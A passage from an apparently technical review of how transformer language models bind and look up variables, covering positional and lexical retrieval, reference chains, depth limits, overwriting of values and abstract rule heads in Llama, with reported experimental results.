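To fit the equation, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in lists of 20 groups. They averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination, then used 70% of the averages for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2b on the music task.

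| Version | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All probability on group i_P | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full equation averages 0.95, compared with 0.50 for a uniform guess and 0.44 for position alone. Position alone does worse than guessing because it puts all the probability on one group and none on the many others that the model often chooses. Keeping all three terms but replacing the bell curve with a single spike at i_P lowers the average to 0.85, so the curve's spread reflects the model's real behaviour.

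The equation's score of 0.95 is for averages, so it doesn't mean that the equation predicts 95% of individual answers. The equation also treats the three signals as independent, although the experiments showed some interaction. The lexical signal was stronger when it led to a group near the positional signal's group, and weaker when it led to one near the reflexive signal's group.

The interventions create conflicts that ordinary text doesn't contain. When the researchers made the positional route agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2b consistently gave the answer that both routes indicated. Imprecise positional information may therefore do little harm as long as another route leads to the right item.

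### Filler text and position encodings

To make the texts less artificial, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Moderate amounts hardly changed the behaviour of Gemma-2-2b. As the filler increased towards 500 tokens between groups, lexical retrieval weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, even though the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. The researchers suggest that this combination could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

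The balance between the routes also depends on how a model encodes position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of test on 22 models. Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, and thirteen of the models apply it in the same way in every attention layer. In all thirteen, positional retrieval was the most common of the three routes. The other nine vary the encoding from layer to layer, and two of these leave it out of some layers. In all nine, either lexical or reflexive retrieval was the most common.

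These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models with the same size and training settings. The first had rotary encoding in every layer, and every layer could attend to the whole text. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to a window of 128 tokens, which did not reduce positional retrieval. The third also had no position encoding in the remaining layers, and the ratio of positional to other retrieval fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A probe could still identify an item's place in a list of 20, but the probe's accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 82.7%. Its accuracy at identifying the object linked to that item stayed at about 99%.

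Relying more on content helped in one task and hurt in another. When a task asked for every number linked to a key, the model without position encoding in its global layers scored 80.8%, against 35.0% for the fully rotary model. In another task, the model had to find the number that belonged to one of four similar keys, each made of four words. When the keys had two words in common, the fully rotary model was right 84.6% of the time, against 57.4% for the model without position encoding in its global layers. Similar keys cause crosstalk in any search by content, so this result is consistent with a greater reliance on content. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model with windows and full rotary encoding scored only 75.4%, although it relied on position at least as much as the fully rotary model.

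### Models trained on images

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that training on images can change how a small transformer looks things up in text. Each text listed coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, followed by an item label for each shape. The model had to give the label of the shape with a particular colour. It trained on lists of up to eight shapes and solved these perfectly, but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer lists. The researchers then trained it with images in place of the shape lists before returning to text. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%, although training had still never included more than eight shapes.

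By blocking attention and training probes, Buzeta and colleagues worked out what had changed. The model trained only on text used order:

1. The colour in the question finds the same colour in the list of shapes and copies its place, for instance "first".
2. Each shape in the list of labels finds the same shape in the list of shapes and copies its place too.
3. The item label next to that shape copies the place from it.
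4. The last position copies "first" from the question and looks for the item label marked "first".

This model connects "red" and "circle" only through their shared position in the list and never combines them in one vector. It therefore fails when a list has positions it never learned to handle.

After training on images, the model carried the colour itself from step to step. It copied "red" to the neighbouring word "circle", and from there to the second mention of the circle and the item label beside it. At the last position, the model could then look up the label marked "red". In some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the image encoder, the model used the shape as the key instead.

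Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage counting because a shape can appear anywhere in the picture. Images also take up many tokens, so the model might have improved just because it adapted to longer inputs. To check this, they padded the texts with tokens that the model couldn't attend to. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, so longer inputs explain only part of the improvement.

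Large models show a similar but mostly smaller difference. The ratio of lexical to positional retrieval was 1.82 in Qwen3 and 2.46 in its image-trained version, while for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 the ratios of the two versions differed by only about 0.1. The absolute ratios are less reliable. Buzeta and colleagues found more lexical than positional retrieval in Qwen2.5, whereas Enouen and Galhotra found about twice as much positional as lexical retrieval in Qwen2.5-7B. The mix varies a lot between tasks, so comparing models within one study is safer.

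Order becomes useful again when the question is about where things are. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they replaced the vector at the last position with one from a different image and question. When they did this at layers 20 to 22, the model named the square in the original image that was in the same place as the answer in the other image. When they did it at later layers, the model gave the other image's answer. The model thus works out the place first and then fetches the colour, as in the lookbacks found in text.

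In a vision–language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, which a language model reads like tokens. Cui and colleagues found that information about the objects' order comes mainly from the encoder and extends beyond the objects into strips of background around them. Swapping only the vectors of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips as well did. When the researchers removed the order information from the encoder's output, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, because the language model then built its own order codes at the squares.

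On photographs of complex scenes, the researchers strengthened the encoder's order information in every image vector. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while using random directions instead corrected 10% and 13%. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which favours the method, but they also report gains when they chose it using other images.

### Which of these is a pointer

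Lexical retrieval is content-addressed lookup, in which the model has to search the list for a position marked with Ann's name. It doesn't use a pointer, because the word "Ann" contains no information about where "ale" is.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive signal a direct pointer. Like a pointer, it has to be followed to get the answer, and it leads nowhere if the target is missing. However, it still leads to "pie" when "pie" is in the second group of the source text and the third group of the base text, whereas an address would have led to whatever was in the base text's second group. The signal therefore seems to identify its target by what it is rather than where it is, more like a search term for one particular word. It still meets Hinton's definition of a symbol, because it gives access to a representation stored elsewhere.

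The positional signal is the closest to a C pointer. It works whatever the words are, and the same position leads to different content in a new text, just as address 1000 holds different content in another computer. But it is less precise than a C pointer, because it indicates only an approximate position, while a C address specifies an exact cell.

How much this matters depends on the width of the bell curve. With the invented weight of 10 and a σ of 1, the positional term alone makes the right group 4.8 times as likely as its neighbour. With a σ of 3, that ratio falls to 1.07, and the right group is less than four times as likely as even the most distant group, so the signal barely separates neighbours and doesn't rule out distant groups. "Faulty pointer" is a fair name for a slightly blurred signal, since its errors fall near the target and the same kind of code works well at the ends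 of the list. The name doesn't fit a signal too wide to favour any single group, because such a signal only narrows the search to part of the list.

The middle of a 20-group list seems to lie between these cases. Position alone explains about a fifth of the answers there, four times what a random choice among 20 groups would give. A C program would fail with a pointer this unreliable because it can't correct a wrong address. A language model can usually also use the word in the question.

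## Chains of references and values that change

In a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", one lookup leads from a person to what they love, and the pairing never changes. Program variables differ from such pairs mainly through indirection and reassignment. The line `y = x` makes one variable refer to another, so a system needs more than one lookup to find the value of `y`, and a later line can give `x` a new value. Errors also compound along a chain of lookups. If each lookup finds the right line 90% of the time, four in a row succeed only 66% of the time.

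### A transformer that learned to follow references

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on short programs to see whether it would learn to follow references. Each program has 17 lines. Sixteen of them set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last asks for the value of one variable. Three of the lines might be

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

so that a question about `z` has the answer 8. Chains have up to four assignments. The remaining lines are distractors, and some of them branch off the right chain. The programs usually contain several long chains, because with simpler programs a model could learn to pick the value at the end of the longest one.

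The model has 12 layers with eight heads each, and 37.8 million parameters. It trained on 450,000 programs, and its accuracy rose in jumps.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 12% | Answers with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly picks the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the references |

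Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data, and the model learned to handle the missing combinations too. It therefore meets the criterion of arbitrary pairing, at least for letters and digits that appeared in training.

To trace the route from `b = 8` to the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and used interchange interventions to copy vectors from the altered program's run, one position and layer at a time. The digit moved along the chain from the "8" to the "b" in `q = b`, then to the "q" in `z = q`, and then to the question. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 are mostly responsible for the first step, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 for the second and third. Three heads in layer 11 move the result to the answer position.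 One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model does not have a separate head for every link.

At the right-hand side of a line, the vector represents both a digit and the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found that the digit and the name occupy separate subspaces, with 10 directions for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. At a later line, the model can therefore match on the name and retrieve the digit.

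Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, but probes at the ends of lines could identify only 31% of the assigned values, even in the best layer. The model seems to move the values it needs without assembling the program's whole state in one place. Each line also gets its own copy of the digit, as in the C statement `j = i`, instead of a pointer to the original.

### What the traces leave open

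The model kept its first-line shortcut. If the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, the digit moves directly to the end of the question after the first layer, without passing along the chain. The model stays accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer is on line 2 or later. But if the answer is on line 1, the shortcut fails on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, and accuracy drops sharply. The near-perfect test scores thus came from both a general method and a shortcut that happened to suit the training data.

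In four-step chains, the traced signal disappears after the second assignment, although the model still answers correctly. By then the digit may be at several positions, so changing just one would have no effect. The swaps show how the digit moves but not whether the model also moves references, because the original and altered programs contain the same references and differ only in one digit.

The model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. A model that follows one reference per layer in layers 6 to 9 could not follow chains that long. The model might instead combine several references at once or use another shortcut. If the test programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines for distractors.

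Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose an explanation for the late, sudden jump in accuracy. In softmax attention, the training signal that reaches a position's score is proportional to that position's attention weight. Early in training, heads attend to frequent symbols such as "=" and ";". If such a symbol scores 7 higher than the right variable, the variable's weight is about 0.001 and its score hardly changes. Once attention to the symbols weakens, the signal grows quickly. In their small transformer, trained on synthetic code, attention to the variables overtook attention to the symbols just as accuracy rose. Their theory also predicts that heads learn to attend to the next link of a chain before they learn to fetch the final value directly. The theory fits Wu and colleagues' model only loosely, because that model's early shortcut was a preference for certain lines, not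 for punctuation.

### Doubling the reach

Because the heads in a layer work independently, a lookup that depends on the result of another lookup must happen in a later layer. Suppose a program sets `a = 5`, `b = a`, `c = b` and so on up to `h = g`, and then asks for `h`. Starting from the line for `h`, a system that follows one reference at a time needs seven lookups: `g`, `f`, `e`, `d`, `c`, `b` and `a`.

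Three rounds are enough if all the lines are updated at once. In each round, the variable each line currently holds is replaced with whatever that variable's line holds.

| Line for | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b | a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| c | b | a | 5 | 5 |
| d | c | b | 5 | 5 |
| e | d | c | a | 5 |
| f | e | d | b | 5 |
| g | f | e | c | 5 |
| h | g | f | d | 5 |

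After one round, `h` points to `f` instead of `g`. In the next round it copies `f`'s current reference, `d`, and in the last it copies the 5 that `d` already holds. Each line reaches twice as far along the chain after every round, so a chain of 1,000 assignments takes 10 rounds instead of 999 lookups. Most of this work is for lines that may be irrelevant to the question, but attention processes all positions in parallel anyway.

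Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can follow chains this way. Their task extends the induction head. The model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter, takes the letter after it, and repeats this k times. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to the "c" after the "b" before it. Their theorem states that a causally masked transformer with one head per layer can do this for every k with

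⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight steps take 5 layers and 1,000 steps take 11. The theorem assumes that the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length and that the network can compute any function at a single position.

Sanford and colleagues also prove that depth must grow at least in proportion to log k if the network is small compared with k and k grows as a power of the text's length. The proof relies on an unproved conjecture that parallel computers need a number of communication rounds that grows with the logarithm of the ring's size to distinguish one large ring of connected points from two rings of half the size.

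Transformers can learn the doubling method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers on sequences of 100 letters, with k from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for k up to 4, five for k up to 8 and six for k up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps in the proof.

### What one layer cannot do

With a single layer, even one reference can be too many. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a text that names everyone's mother, then gives the mothers' professions, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to produce the answer at the word "John". If each list has n entries, a layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number cannot always succeed when

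H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof counts bits:

1. With n mothers and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists of professions. Specifying one takes n log₂ n bits.
2. The query at "John" cannot depend on who his mother is, because that information is still at another position. Whatever the heads bring back has to serve for any mother.
3. From the list of professions, each head brings back d numbers for the weighted sum of the values and one number for the softmax total. This makes H(d + 1)p bits in all.
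4. If that is less than n log₂ n, two different lists must produce the same bits. The layer then gives the same answer for both, even when John's mother has a different profession in each.

With 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can retrieve 8,320 bits, which covers lists of about 850 entries. Peng and colleagues also give a lower limit on the error rate, which would be 21% for this layer on lists of 2,000 entries chosen at random.

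Adding a second layer overcomes this limit, because the first layer can bring the mother's name to "John" and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound no longer holds for several layers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism to overcome such limits.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to deeper models without relying on a conjecture. In its task, each step depends on the previous result and on one item from the question. The question comes last, so the mask prevents earlier positions from using these items to combine steps in advance, which rules out doubling. Chen and colleagues prove that a model with L layers fails at L such steps unless it is very large, while a small model with L + 1 layers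 succeeds. Without the mask, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough.

"Very large" is relative to the length of the text, and the bound applies only when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the text. For two layers with the same heads as before, Hdp is 8,192, and n would have to be at least 8,192²⁵⁶, a number with about 1,000 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) accordingly treats the bound as a conceptual motivation and not as a prediction about real models.

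For plain chains, where the question supplies only the starting point, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) says that whether a similar bound holds appears to be an open question, but reports evidence that more steps require more layers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that no fixed number of layers can find the end of a chain at every length, provided that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. This is compatible with the doubling method, because its number of layers also grows, though slowly.

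### Writing the steps out

A model can avoid the depth limit by writing down intermediate results, a method known as chain of thought. To find `h`, it can write that `h` is `g`, that `g` is `f`, and so on. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the next lookup can start at the first layer and use the previous result. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the straightforward solution to pointer chasing, in which each step attends to the position that the previous step returned.

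A one-layer model that writes out its steps can solve the task on which Chen and colleagues prove that several layers fail without them. But a one-layer model loses the benefit of doubling. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a model must write at least k tokens to follow k references, unless its size grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. They leave open how far a deeper model could shorten the written chain. In principle, a model that can follow four references in one pass would need to write down only every fourth variable.

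*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses circuit depth to measure how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. A transformer can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in series. It should therefore need to write out its reasoning, where people can read it, for tasks that require long serial computations.

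Written steps can also make training easier. If the training data include the intermediate variables, each lookup gets its own learning signal, whereas a model trained only on final answers has to learn the whole chain from them. Zhao and Du argue that including the steps helps most with deep chains, where the signal from the final answer is weakest.

### Old values stay in the text

Reassignment causes a different difficulty. Suppose a program runs `x = 1`, then `x = 2`, and then reads `x`. The causal mask prevents the second line from changing the first line's key and value, so a query for `x` matches both keys. If both keys have the same score, each value gets half the weight. If the newer key's score is 4.6 higher, the 2 gets a weight of 0.99, but that lead is not enough when many old values share the lower score.

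| Number of old values | Weight of the current value with a lead of 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.61 |
| 399 | 0.20 |

Rotary position encoding does not guarantee that the later of two identical keys gets the higher score, even though recency should help. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the two scores is a sum of sine terms that depend on the distances, and that this sum can be negative.

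Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured how much old values interfere with recall of the latest one. They gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", with 3 to 400 updates per key, and asked for the last value of each. The models included then-current versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and open models from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one when there were few updates, but came from further back as the number grew, and eventually many were words that had never appeared in the text.

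Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly. Larger models resisted interference better, but the maximum length of text a model could process made no significant difference. To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% when it was asked about 46. Length therefore can't be the only cause, but this test varied the number of answers the model had to give, not the number of old values for each key.

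Guo and colleagues used a cleaner control, comparing texts of equal length with and without overwriting. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without overwriting but got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The error rates from 2025 therefore don't predict how well current models handle simple overwriting.

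### Available but not selected

A model that returns an old value may still encode the current one. Guo and colleagues studied cases where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave old values in dialogues about changing preferences. They trained a probe on the final layer at the answer position. It assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3–6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. In Qwen, old values also received a share of attention 19 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers.

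Interventions indicate that the matching half of attention is partly responsible. Guo and colleagues paired failed prompts with successful ones in which the earlier assignments belonged to other variables. Copying the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed run closed about half of the score gap between the right and wrong answers. Copying the current value's key widened the gap. The old values' keys therefore contributed more to the failures than any defect in the current value's key.

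The researchers could also correct many errors by adding a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracting it from those of the old values. This raises the current value's lead by 2β, so a β of 2.3 turns an even split of attention between two values into 99 to 1. When β was adjusted for each input, accuracy rose from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment shows that attention controls which value the model chooses, but because a separate program had already identified the current value, it doesn't show that the model can choose correctly unaided.

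Mentioning an old value can make a model answer with it, whereas a comment in a C program that mentions an old value of `x` has no effect on `x`. In one test, the dialogue stated explicitly that a preference was no longer current. Qwen still gave the old preference 15% of the time, and 37% of the time when this statement was closer to the question.

### Updates that depend on other variables

A variable can also get its new value from another variable, as when two variables swap contents. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* tests this with boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then says to swap the items in S and R. The model could update its record of both boxes when it reads the swap instruction, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when asked a question.

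Experiments on two Gemma and two Llama models support the second account. To say what is in Box R, the models retrieved "sock" directly from its original mention, not from an updated record at the swap. Information about the swap redirected the lookup from R to S, mainly after the question. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads behaved like a pointer. When the researchers replaced the group's attention pattern with one from a text in which the answer was in the first position, the model shifted towards "rabbit", the item in the first position of the original text.

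Leaving the pairs unchanged and redirecting the lookup works well for one swap. With many swaps, the model must combine them all after the question arrives, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can perform.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of update by how much of the history they require. Its benchmark, StateBench, contains programs with up to 64,000 assignments. The table compares 275-million-parameter transformers trained on up to 256 assignments with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

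| Update | Example | Small transformers | Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | `x = 4`, never changed | Fail on much longer programs | Strong |
| New value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Fail on much longer programs | Strong |
| Change to its own value | `x = x + 5` | Fail on much longer programs | Chance level by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Exchange | Swap `x` and `y` | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Chance level by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

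When a program only overwrites `x`, a model needs just the last assignment to find its value. If the program then keeps adding to `x`, the model also needs every addition since that assignment, but it can add them in any order. Swaps between variables are harder still because their order matters too. If the earlier conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can track arbitrary swaps among five or more variables in programs of every length, unless it writes out its steps.

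This distinction helps explain why strong models still fail in Guo and colleagues' hardest test, a log of 2,048 operations that pass items between 16 storage slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current contents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other responses hit the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when the text stated the current contents. The best models now have little trouble with simple overwriting, but they had trouble with long sequences of dependent changes in both sets of tests.

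Networks that overwrite their memory have an advantage here. Gated DeltaNet, a relative of linear attention, uses Schlag and colleagues' rule of adding β(v − v_old)kᵀ to the memory M. If β can go up to 2 instead of 1, a single update can swap two variables. For example, if M = (1, 2) holds the values of `x` and `y`, and k = (0.707, −0.707), then reading M with k gives v_old = 0.707 − 1.414 = −0.707. With v = 0 and β = 2, the update adds 1.414 × (0.707, −0.707) = (1, −1), so M becomes (2, 1). In StateBench, small Gated DeltaNet models handled the first three kinds of update at all lengths. With β up to 2, they also handled swaps in programs up to about ten times as long as those in training.

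### Indirection in a model of the prefrontal cortex

Kriete, Noelle, Cohen and O'Reilly (2013) built indirection into a model of the brain in *Indirection and Symbol-Like Processing in the Prefrontal Cortex and Basal Ganglia*. In their model, the prefrontal cortex, which helps keep information in mind, consists of separate groups of neurons that can each hold one item. The basal ganglia, structures deeper in the brain, act as gates that control when a group takes in a new item and when it passes its item on.

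Some groups hold fillers, such as the words of a sentence. Others hold the location of a filler, so the group for "agent" might indicate which group contains "Ann". To retrieve the agent, the basal ganglia use this location to open that group's output gate. Kriete and colleagues compare the arrangement to a pointer in a computer. Because the pointer refers to a location and not to a particular word, the network could handle words in roles they had not filled during training.

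The brain model most resembles a transformer in the indirect step, because in both a stored item determines where the next fetch goes. A group of neurons in the brain model replaces its old item when its input gate opens, whereas a transformer keeps the old entry and has to select the new one. The brain model is also less flexible in how many references it can hold, because its designers fixed the groups and their connections in advance. The transformer of Wu and colleagues had no dedicated groups and learned from examples which positions to use.

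## Rules over abstract variables

A question such as "Who loves jam?" contains a word that can start a lookup, but some tasks have no such word. In "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", the next syllable should be "wo", because the third syllable in each group repeats the first. To continue the series, a system has to apply a rule to places that any syllable can fill. If A and B stand for these places, the pattern is ABA, while "ga ti ti, li na na" follows the pattern ABB.

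### The infant experiments

*Rule learning by seven-month-old infants* (Marcus et al., 1999) tested whether infants learn rules over variables. Some infants heard two minutes of ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer during sentences with the unfamiliar pattern.

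The infants could not have relied on which syllables usually follow one another, because the test syllables were new. But they might have noticed only that ABB contains a doubled syllable and ABA does not. Marcus and colleagues therefore compared ABB with AAB, which also contains a doubled syllable, and infants told these apart too.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants represent relations between variables, and that the standard networks of the time could not explain the result. Seidenberg and Elman replied with a network that did distinguish the patterns in new syllables. They had first trained it to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and Marcus objected that this training signal already contained the rule.

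A learner that detects only whether syllables are the same or different can tell ABA from ABB without representing A or B. But it has to recognise sameness in syllables it has never heard, which is already an operation that works for any value. Looking times can't distinguish this account from one with rules over variables, because both predict that infants will notice a change of pattern.

### Networks that keep variables apart from values

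Some researchers built the separation between variables and values into a network. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2021) describe the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, in which the part that learns the rule never receives the items themselves. It works on sequences of images:

1. An encoder turns each image into a vector.
2. A controller, which has no access to these vectors, produces a key for each image. The memory stores the key together with the image's vector.
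3. When another image arrives, the network compares its vector with the stored ones and gives the controller the key of the best match.

On an ABA sequence, the controller detects that the third image matches the key of the first, but it has no access to what either image looks like. The keys act as variables and the image vectors as their values. After training on only a few images, the network applied its rules almost perfectly to new ones.

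The Abstractor, a variant of the transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues introduced, makes the same separation within attention. Its values do not come from the input but from a separate set of learned vectors, as Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The attention formula becomes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) S

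where S contains the same vectors for every input. Suppose S has one vector for each place in a group, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and each query matches only identical syllables. At the end of "ga ti ga", the query matches the first and third positions, so the output is (s₁ + s₃) / 2. The output for "li na li" is exactly the same, while "ga ti ti" gives (s₂ + s₃) / 2. The output thus identifies the pattern but reveals nothing about the syllables.

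### Three kinds of attention head in Llama

An ordinary transformer computes its values from the input, so its design does not force it to ignore which tokens fill the places. Yang and colleagues suspected that large language models had nevertheless learned something like the Abstractor. They mainly studied Llama-3.1 70B, using prompts that contained two complete groups and the first two items of a third. Each group was made of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, such as "iac" and "ilege". The model completed 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly.

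They propose that three kinds of attention head do the work, one after another. With the infants' syllables in place of random tokens, the prompt "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" would go through these steps:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "li", the query represents "li" and matches the key at the first "li". The value there is not the syllable but its place in the group, "first". The head thereby marks the second "li" as an instance of A.
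2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, the query represents the place in the group that comes next, and it matches the keys at the third items of the finished groups. The value there is the variable A, so the head predicts that the next item is A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, turn the variable back into a token. The query represents A, the keys at "wo" and "fe" represent A and B, and the value at the matching position is the syllable "wo".

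If the finished groups were "ga ti ti" and "li na na", the first step would retrieve "second" instead of "first". The second step would predict B, and the third would fetch "fe". In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues call the last step a form of dereferencing, because the model uses a variable as a pointer to its value.

To check what the vectors represent, Yang and colleagues compared them across prompts in which the same token was sometimes A and sometimes B. The vectors should be similar across prompts with the same variable if they represent variables, or across prompts with the same token if they represent tokens. Each cell in the table gives the correlation with the pattern of similarities expected for variables, followed by the correlation with the pattern expected for tokens.

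| | Symbol abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.30 / 0.41 | See below | 0.57 / 0.06 |
| Key | 0.62 / 0.22 | See below | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Value | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.55 |
| Output | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The outputs fit the proposal well, since the first two kinds of head produce variables and the third produces tokens. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit less well, because they should represent tokens but more closely resemble the pattern for variables. A query for "li" can still match the right key as long as part of the key represents the token.

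Ordinary induction heads match on the previous word, so symbolic induction heads might match on the previous variable instead of the place in the group. Because both possibilities predict the same similarities for queries and keys in ABA and ABB, Yang and colleagues tested them with four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB. Place in the group fitted the results better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, against 0.33 and 0.29 for the previous variable.

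### Changing the rule but not the answer

Correlations don't show that the model uses these vectors, so Yang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. The base text could be "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", which follows ABA, and the source text "ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo", which follows ABB. The answer to both is "wo", and each finished group ends in the same syllable in both texts. Only the variable that this syllable represents is different, A in the base text and B in the source text.

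| Heads that the swap targets | Where the new vector goes | Source text | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Third item of each finished group | ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | fe |
| Symbolic induction | End of the prompt | ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | fe |
| Retrieval | End of the prompt | ga ti ga, li na li, fe wo | fe |

In the first two rows, "fe" is the wrong answer to both texts, like "beer" in the restaurant stories. A head that transferred only the source text's answer would leave "wo" unchanged. A head that transfers the variable B should make the model pick the second item of the last group, which is "fe" in the base text. In the last row, both texts follow the same rule and only their answers differ, so the swap should affect heads that carry the token itself.

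As the proposal predicts, swapping the variable had an effect in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, while swapping the token had an effect in later layers. Relatively few heads produced these effects.

These effects show that the heads push the model toward the answer each swap is predicted to produce, but not how often the model's answer changes. Yang and colleagues score each swap by how much it raises the predicted answer's logit, its raw score before the final softmax, relative to the original answer's. Suppose the original answer "wo" leads the predicted answer "fe" by 6 before the swap and by 5 after it. The score is 1, which makes "fe" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "wo" as before, but the model still answers "wo". The highest scores for individual heads in Llama-3.1 70B were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction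 and 1.2 for retrieval.

Yang and colleagues then removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

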